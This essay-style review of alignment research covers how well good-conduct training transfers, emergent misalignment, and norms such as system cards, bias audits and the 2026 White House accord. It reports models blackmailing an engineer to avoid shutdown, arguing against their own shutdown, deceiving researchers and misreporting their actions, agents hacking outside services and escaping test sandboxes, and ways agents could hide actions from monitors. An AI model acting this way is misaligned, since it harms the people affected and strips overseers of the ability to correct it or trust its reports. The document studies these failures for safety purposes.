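A company can also filter a model's outputs, which protects users but doesn't change the model or explain its behaviour. Filters are especially weak against implicit bias, because individual outputs may contain nothing offensive. A suggestion that Ben should lead a management workshop is harmless by itself. The bias appears only when the model repeatedly assigns management to men across hundreds of similar requests, and a filter that checks each message separately can't detect that pattern. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to moderate its own biased answers, it largely failed to detect the bias.

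Work that changes the model is more informative, even when it fails. Sun and colleagues' repair tested an explanation of the bias. They found that early layers mattered most and that the repair had a side effect on the model's ability to follow instructions. The repair also reduced open bias, although its training examples were meant to address ambiguous uses of "black" and "white". This is some evidence that the repair changed more than the model's answers to one test.

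Even so, a repair inside the model can also produce surface compliance. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether their model had become fairer to speakers of African American English. Similarly, a model trained to give two dialects equal scores might still treat people differently because of their names or where they live. Researchers could train a model on word associations alone and then test it on dialect to see whether the repair also reduces a related bias that the training left out. This test wouldn't show whether good conduct spreads to very different kinds of task.

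Output filters may still help protect people from dangerous systems. A filter that only removes slurs from a chatbot's replies isn't tested against a model that is trying to get past it. Researchers could learn something relevant to alignment by giving a capable model a reason to get past a filter and studying how it tries.

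## Whether training for good conduct carries over to high-stakes behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly on one task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. Developers hope that good conduct also carries over, from the tasks a model is trained on to others where far more is at stake.

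### How misconduct spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found the same effect in other fields. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, a subtly wrong answer and an absurdly wrong answer to each (for instance, telling someone never to see a doctor). They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

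The team tested the copies with 44 prompts, one of which asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. A response counted as misaligned if it showed a wish to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. Training on correct answers caused no misalignment, but training on wrong answers caused it in every subject. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and a developer checking the training data would find them harder to notice.

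Models can also become broadly misaligned without any bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score, yet it became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects. In its reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

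The team also repeated both experiments on versions of the models that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiment, where models learned to imitate someone else's wrong answers, this safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned they became. It gave some protection in the reinforcement learning experiment, where models were rewarded for their own wrong answers; the versions without it became substantially more misaligned.

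### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. The autoencoder is a second network that breaks this list down into a few recurring patterns, called features, from a set of 2.1 million. People can often guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

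The team selected 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad answers, then tested which of them affected the model's behaviour. To test a feature, they replaced h, the list of numbers at one layer of the network, with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. They limited α so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

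The feature with the strongest effect was most active on abusive speech by morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the models trained on bad answers. It was also active when users tried to get round a model's safeguards by asking the model to play a character. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

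Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. On their account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, so it also picks up their other habits.

Later work on four open-weight models supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got well-behaved models to misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature. They also brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

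A feature that represents toxic speech controls much of the misconduct in these experiments, which connects toxicity to alignment more closely than the weakness of toxicity filters would suggest. Researchers who study how a model comes to talk like an abusive character may therefore also learn something about how it comes to recommend crimes.

The feature can also reveal a problem that ordinary questions miss. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature was clearly more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Broad misconduct appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. That model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but on other tests it was more deceptive than before and more likely to sabotage oversight.

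However, strengthening the toxic persona feature makes a model talk like a comically evil character, and a system that could deceive its supervisors for long would presumably be more discreet. The feature also doesn't control every kind of misconduct, since strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods.

The misaligned models were easy to correct. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Training on good conduct in one subject had stopped the misconduct from spreading but had not fully removed the original habit. Wang and colleagues caution that only this kind of misalignment is known to be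 so easy to fix, and they already knew what to look for.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tried to make good conduct spread in the same way. They wrote realistic conversations around 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about irreversible damage and consistent standards of fairness. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots brighter for an important visit in 50 minutes. A good answer limits any update to a few robots that are charging and can return to the old software, rather than updating all of them for the sake of appearances.

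These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning for one OpenAI model. A second model had the same amount of training without them. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models on 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour that other people had developed or that OpenAI had built for other purposes. The first model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After the team corrected for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

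In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for cheating on coding tasks and for deception in its written reasoning. This is the best evidence so far that training on an everyday problem can improve conduct on a very different one. Unreliable medical advice already harms people, and cheating on coding tasks resembles what OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

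The health training was unusual, though, because it rewarded traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues had chosen because alignment researchers worry about them, such as accepting correction. A company that only rewarded medically accurate answers might get much less transfer. Fairness was one of the 15 traits in the main experiment, but the team didn't train a model on fairness alone, so its contribution is unknown.

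Alignment tests also show little sign of measuring one general level of good conduct. When the team compared these tests across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's score on one test was a poor guide to its score on another. The largest common component accounted for 28.2% of the variation in scores, whereas the equivalent figure for general ability among the chat models Ren and colleagues studied was 70.8%. Training that improves scores on many tests at once is therefore impressive, but a company can't use a few good results to infer how a model will do on other tests.

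The improvements also seemed to persist despite harmful instructions and fine-tuning. Instructions to play a harmful character affected the trained model less than the comparison model. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice did somewhat less damage to the trained model's health answers, and far less to its conduct elsewhere. But the comparison model in the fine-tuning experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the difference may be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to separate the two effects.

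### Where chat training falls short

In other experiments, good conduct carried over only partly. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat in realistic training went on to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved the models' behaviour in chats, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts for itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, cite the study as evidence that such training fails to generalise beyond chat-like settings.

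Anthropic had already run into a similar problem with Claude 4, its main family of models in mid-2025. In one test, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an employee named Kyle was about to shut the model down and suggested that he was having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, describes running a scaled-down version of the company's alignment training on a smaller model. Misconduct in the agentic tests fell only slightly and levelled off early.

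Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it had learned to expect from AI characters in fiction. This fits the idea that misconduct comes from characters learned in pretraining. But the model also misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

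They also found that the model improved faster on the agentic tests when they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chat training conversations, even though the model never needed the tools and the users' requests stayed the same. The effect was small, but it suggests that one problem with the original training was its narrow range of situations, which developers can widen without making every training example an agentic task.

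### Teaching reasons as well as actions

The obvious fix was to train the model on scenarios like the ones it had failed. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI could have reached its goal unethically but didn't. They then measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three similar kinds of scenario.

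| Training examples | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation | 15% |
| An AI resists and explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The first set of examples helped little, even though every one showed the right action in a similar situation. To get examples with better reasoning, the team told the model that wrote them to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority. They removed this instruction before training, so the new model was trained only on the answers.

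The advice examples matter more as evidence of transfer because they were ordinary conversations in which the user faced the dilemma. Training on them worked as well as training on the best set of tempting scenarios, using about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did better on a wider audit of misconduct. Most of the benefit came from having Claude revise each draft answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that revision, the misconduct rate was 19%.

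Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tempting scenarios close to those in the test, and the model almost stopped blackmailing people. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios. This resembles the covert bias that remained in models after they had learned to answer direct questions about race politely.

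Kutasov and colleagues believe that explanations help because they teach the principles behind good behaviour. An experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, gives some reason for doubt. They trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then checked whether it did the same with questions on other subjects. It did so 10.3% of the time when trained on the examples alone, and 94.5% of the time when each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer. But the rate was still 62.5% when that sentence was replaced with an irrelevant one about the question being part of a larger set, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

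Boxing an answer is very different from refusing to blackmail someone, and the reason was only one sentence long. Still, the result shows that training on explanations can improve a model's generalisation even when the model learns little from their content. Researchers who want to attribute the improvement to the reasons should compare training on them with training on irrelevant text of the same kind.

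Explanations can strengthen bad conduct too. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue against its own shutdown, and it argued most strongly after training on answers that explained why its continued operation mattered. Training on explanations is therefore a way to give a model whichever values the developer chooses. That makes it useful for alignment in Christiano's sense, but its effect on existential risk depends on which values the developer chooses.

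### Changing what a model expects of AI systems

If models misbehave because they were trained on text about misbehaving AI, developers could train them on different text, either in pretraining or in midtraining, a stage after most of pretraining in which a model learns from additional selected documents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training data. For two others, they added documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the data. Some of these documents looked like news reports or research papers, and others like science fiction.

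The team then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training data | Situations like those in the added documents | Situations from a textbook that the documents didn't cover |
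|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to situations the documents hadn't covered. Average performance on seven tests of ability dropped by at most four percentage points as a result.

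Next, Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning, including about 150,000 safety examples that mostly concerned toxicity and other misuse. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model previously trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model previously trained on text about well-behaved AI. This is one of the few direct comparisons between ordinary safety training and training about loss of control. The ordinary training seems to have helped a little, but much less than documents about the problem itself. They suspect that the mismatch between the two kinds of data also explains why the best model became slightly worse after fine-tuning.

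A multiple-choice question mainly tests a model's predictions of what an AI assistant would do. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of whether such predictions affect behaviour. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, a second copy on the documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

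On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On most of the chat tests, both models trained on text about AI did at least as well as the one that wasn't, and it made little difference whether the AI in that text behaved well or badly. The model trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail someone in a chat version of the scenario, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. The three models had similar average scores on agentic tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

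OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the example it sets is good or bad. The documents might also help a model recognise that it is being tested, and if so, some of the improvement on chat tests would be misleading. The researchers used one set of documents, added them after pretraining and left out safety training, so another version of the method might work better. Their result is still a good reason not to treat the fall from 45% to 9% as a forecast of how agents will behave.

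Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success when they trained models on discussions of Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who behaved admirably. The stories described the characters' thoughts and feelings, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. None was specifically about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

In a further experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning used exercises aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's used mathematics and code. The two results are compatible because good conduct may last while developers keep rewarding it, but fade or stop making a difference when they reward only correct solutions. The models' answers also give reason for caution. They differed when the team asked what Claude believed and when it asked what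 the models themselves believed, so a model can learn a great deal about its intended character without fully adopting it.

### How long the training lasts

In model spec midtraining, developers first train a model on documents about a specification, which describes the values or behaviour they want, and then on answers that follow it. Chloe Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2026, and de la Fuente and Conmy retested two models that Li's team had released. Both had been trained on answers in line with a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make them less attached to their own survival, but only one had first been trained on documents about the philosophy.

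The tests measured how often each model would let someone die or copy itself without permission in fictional scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy then continued training both models on harmless, unrelated tasks. They calculated how much of the improvement disappeared. If b is the rate of misconduct in the original model, t the rate just after the alignment training and a the rate after the further training, the share lost is:

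(a − t) / (b − t)

At its worst point, the model that had seen only the answers had lost 88% of the improvement from alignment training, compared with 39% for the model that had read the documents. In a hypothetical case where alignment training cut misconduct from 50% to 10%, misconduct would return to about 45% in the answers-only model and 26% in the other. The researchers ran the comparison only once, so the exact figures could change, but the difference is large.

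The alignment training had also made the models worse at difficult science questions. De la Fuente and Conmy recovered most of this ability by mixing the original model's own answers to unrelated questions into the training on answers from the start. When they added these only after that training, the ability came back but the good conduct faded. A developer could easily make this mistake, because the model would score better on every test of ability.

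Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested midtraining with compassion for animals, a value that few developers train for. They trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with this compassion. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison was uneven because the first model learned from about 27 times as much relevant text.

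In a separate experiment, training on documents about animals also made models more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change in power-seeking, willingness to accept correction or resistance to jailbreaks. The training therefore changed a closely related value but had no detectable effect on the behaviour that matters most for loss of control. The model was small and the test of human compassion was short, so larger experiments could find further effects.

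The advantage of the documents also disappeared quickly. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following, both models scored about 52% on the animal test. The model trained on questions and answers had improved, although the extra examples had nothing to do with animals. This suggests that the test partly measures how well a model answers questions, a common fault in tests of how well models conform to values.

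### What kind of training transfers

Training for good conduct has carried over best when it covered varied situations and taught a model reasons or general traits as well as correct answers. Training on health conversations (Jagadeesh and colleagues) and on ethical advice (Anthropic) improved models' conduct in tasks that looked quite different from the training. There is much less reason to expect such improvement from rewarding inoffensive replies or from training a model on scenarios close to the test. Training on documents about good AI behaviour can help, but the effect depends on what the documents contain and what the developers reward afterwards.

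These results have limits even for current models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced four case studies in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. In most of the successful experiments, companies also tested their own methods, partly with tests that outsiders can't run. Another Anthropic post, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, describes such tests as only proxies for real misalignment.

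None of the experiments shows how a system would behave if people couldn't judge its work. The researchers could tell blackmail from an honest reply, and they or their grading models could recognise bad medical advice. They relied on this judgement both to train and to test the models. Claude's revisions, for example, improved the ethical advice because Claude could already tell which answers fitted the constitution. Nobody can write or check training examples for a plan that neither people nor their AI assistants understand, and success with a model weaker than its judges is poor evidence that the method works when nobody can judge the output.

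Emergent misalignment could make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues warn that if developers can no longer detect cheating, they may unknowingly reward a highly capable model for wrong answers. In their experiments, rewarding wrong answers was enough to cause misconduct in unrelated areas. Unnoticed mistakes in training could therefore spread bad conduct through the same generalisation that developers hope will spread good conduct.

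## Whether norms set for present-day harms have reached catastrophic risks

AI companies now rate the risk that a new model will cause a catastrophe, and they publish the rating in a type of document that fairness researchers designed to report how a model's errors differ by race and sex. This history supports Critch's view that research norms can carry over when techniques do not. Other rules provide weaker evidence, partly because similar rules can arise independently.

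A norm descends from an earlier one if the people who adopt it took it from there, or if an institution set up for the earlier norm starts applying it to a new danger. Otherwise the two only resemble each other. A company that has outsiders test its models for bias, and later has outsiders test them for deception, may have learned from the bias testing or may have borrowed the practice from financial auditing. A norm that spreads to catastrophic risks also does little to support Critch's argument unless it changes what somebody does about a release, a training run or a safeguard.

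### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. The team, mostly at Google, was responding to failures that people had discovered only after companies deployed their systems. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems erred disproportionately often on darker-skinned women.

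A model card lists what a model is and isn't meant to be used for, and breaks its test results down by group. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, because separate figures for race and sex can hide discrimination. They gave the example of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but missed that the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

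The format later spread beyond single models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from the combination of data, model and product. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a system card attached, and cites both Mitchell and colleagues' paper and Meta's work for the term. OpenAI used this format, which came from fairness researchers, to report subtle falsehoods and illicit advice along with "risky emergent behaviors". It also described letting the Alignment Research Center, a group worried about existential risk, test whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself.

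Anthropic's system cards also show signs that they grew out of model cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 links to an online repository called "model-cards", and the corrections listed in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 include changing "model card" to "system card" on one page. By September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covered bias, child safety and election integrity as well as biological weapons and misalignment. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

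It is harder to show that these cards have changed decisions. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the same risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, but it still released both models. It also released Opus 5.5 after finding that, without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests, including those from would-be hackers, less often than any other model in the comparison.

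The tests did affect the safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded protection against biological misuse as earlier models, and temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. But the company could have run the tests and made these decisions without publishing a card, so the decisions are better evidence that testing is useful than that the card format is.

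A published card can also create an obligation. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic made a commitment covering future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5. It followed up in February 2026 with its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, which examines whether the model might secretly undermine the company's work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues over more than 80 pages that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and it sets out each step, so readers can dispute the reasoning in a way a one-word rating doesn't allow. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

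Outsiders have applied such norms to catastrophic risks. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic went further than its evidence when it rated the risk from Opus 4.8 as "very low". The model might have recognised the tests, and the AI systems that judged its alignment were very similar to it. Anthropic had also skipped a new risk report because it thought the model was no more advanced than one it had already assessed.

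Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepted the "low" rating in a November 2026 card but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. His example was how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR had just estimated a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, for a model of similar ability, so Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had no grounds for confidence that Mythos 5.2 was below the relevant threshold. He could make this criticism because the company publishes its reasoning, but he had no power to delay the release.

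Many developers have taken model cards less seriously. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. It also found that cards had a moderate effect on model downloads. The practice of publishing model cards did carry over from present-day harms to catastrophic risk, and it has made companies' claims about catastrophic risk easier to question. But no frontier company is publicly known to have cancelled a release because it would have had to publish an unfavourable card.

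### Bias audits in New York

New York City went further and made a norm law. According to IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*, the city did this in 2021 because hiring software can reflect and reinforce discrimination. Employers who use such software to help choose candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The city can fine employers who don't comply.

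The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a program selects 40% of men and 30% of women for interviews, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the program unless the program violates ordinary discrimination law.

The city has enforced even this modest requirement badly. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors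 made 13 recommendations, and the city may improve, but for the law's first two years employers had little reason to fear being caught if they ignored it.

Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 also deal with AI audits. Legislators could have got the idea from Local Law 144, from financial auditing, or from safety researchers who wanted outsiders to test powerful models. The bills' drafting records would be better evidence of the source than their resemblance to Local Law 144. If the drafters cited New York, called its auditors as witnesses or copied its definition of independence, the bias-audit norm would have carried over at least in part.

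Legislators could learn from New York's experience even if they didn't model their own laws on its law. A rejected applicant may never learn that a program was biased, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss many violations. The Comptroller's findings give officials good reason to inspect AI companies without waiting for a complaint, which could come too late to prevent a catastrophe. This lesson comes from a norm's failure, so a search limited to successful rules that spread could miss it.

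### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement about the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The requirement covered harms of every size, so authors could have discussed anything from biased hiring to human extinction. A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors say whether they have discussed possible negative effects.

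Researchers write impact statements after the research is finished, when it is too late to choose a safer project and they have a strong incentive to describe the harms as remote. The requirement may have made some researchers think about consequences for the first time, but this would be hard to detect, and it doesn't amount to a recorded decision to stop or change dangerous work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper includes an "X-risk sheet", a set of questions for authors about how their work might affect existential risk. The sheet looks like a specialised impact statement, and Hendrycks and Mazeika work in the field that had just tried general impact statements. However, they based their approach on the study of industrial accidents, and use of the sheet was voluntary. A connection to the NeurIPS experiment is plausible, but the similarity doesn't establish it.

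### Disclosures and pauses in 2026

The clearest changes in companies' behaviour came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with it.

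OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted network access and resumed training on 1 October.

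OpenAI has also told other organisations about its agents' misconduct, more than 100 of them according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In one case that OpenAI described publicly, the testing company Irregular had given the fictional target of a hacking exercise a name that matched a real website. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but somebody had misconfigured it, so the models could reach the real site.

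Anthropic similarly disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes stopping outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The incidents also influenced its later testing, since *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions new alignment tests modelled on real incidents.

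OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the norms behind these decisions probably came from computer security, where companies with no interest in AI safety routinely tell the victims of a breach and report flaws to the people who maintain the software. During its September pause, for instance, OpenAI found and reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers then released corrected versions.

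Computer security is also a present-day concern, so this may still be a case of a norm being applied to a larger danger. The agents' behaviour is relevant to loss of control, and the companies responded with practices that already existed for hackers and faulty software. But their response doesn't suggest that work on bias or toxicity prepared them for it. The companies also had more immediate reasons to act, including angry victims and possible legal trouble.

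Outside checks remain limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this. In November OpenAI included incident response and disclosure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which suggests that it now sees disclosure as a standing practice.

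### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, is the best recent example of a safety test stopping a release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond the tasks it was given.

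Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which draws on Reuters, adds that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less inclined to avoid work, but still fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its actions. OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the release and gave no new date.

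OpenAI applied the norm of testing before release to misconduct that alignment researchers worry about, and gave up a product when the results were bad. This shows that a company can follow the norm under some competition, but the norm's origin remains unclear because alignment researchers had asked for tests of deception for years, and customers have their own reasons to reject an agent that opens applications without permission and then misreports what it did. The decision was easier because OpenAI had just launched a strong model and could keep selling it. A company that had fallen behind its rivals might have released the same model with a warning.

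### A dropped pledge and a voluntary accord

Competition has already weakened a norm designed for catastrophic risk. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge came from people who worried about existential risk, so the change can't show that norms about bias fail to carry over. It still counts against the premise that safety norms survive competition, because Anthropic takes the danger more seriously than most companies.

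The new version of the policy also introduced regular risk reports, starting with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. Anthropic thus promised to explain more about the danger but weakened its commitment to stop. This is what one would expect if delay hurts a company against its rivals much more than disclosure does. Anthropic's pauses in some of its training that summer, made without the old pledge, fit this explanation less well. But a pause of a few weeks after an embarrassing incident sets a company back much less than an open-ended pause for a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

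On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says it fits on one page. Each company promises to monitor its models in training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

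Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". In some ways it is weaker than New York's hiring law:

| | Local Law 144 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Discrimination in hiring | Unintended hacking and other failures of alignment; biological, chemical and cyber threats |
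| Who has to comply | Employers and employment agencies that use covered software | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Outside check | Independent bias audit every year | External auditor |
| Who reviews the results | Anyone, because employers must publish them | An independent committee of the company's board |
| Penalty | Fines | None |

The accord covers much greater dangers, but the companies can ignore it more easily. Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, claimed in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. Her question is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

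After meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date. These are deadlines for setting up the process, and the companies haven't agreed on what audit result would stop a release.

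### Where the newer norms came from

The accord's structure resembles the way large American companies check their accounts. Managers set up internal controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm examines the accounts, and a board committee oversees the process. An executive or government lawyer would know this arrangement well without having read anything about bias audits. The accord's immediate cause also appears to have been the year's security incidents and the calls for regulation that followed.

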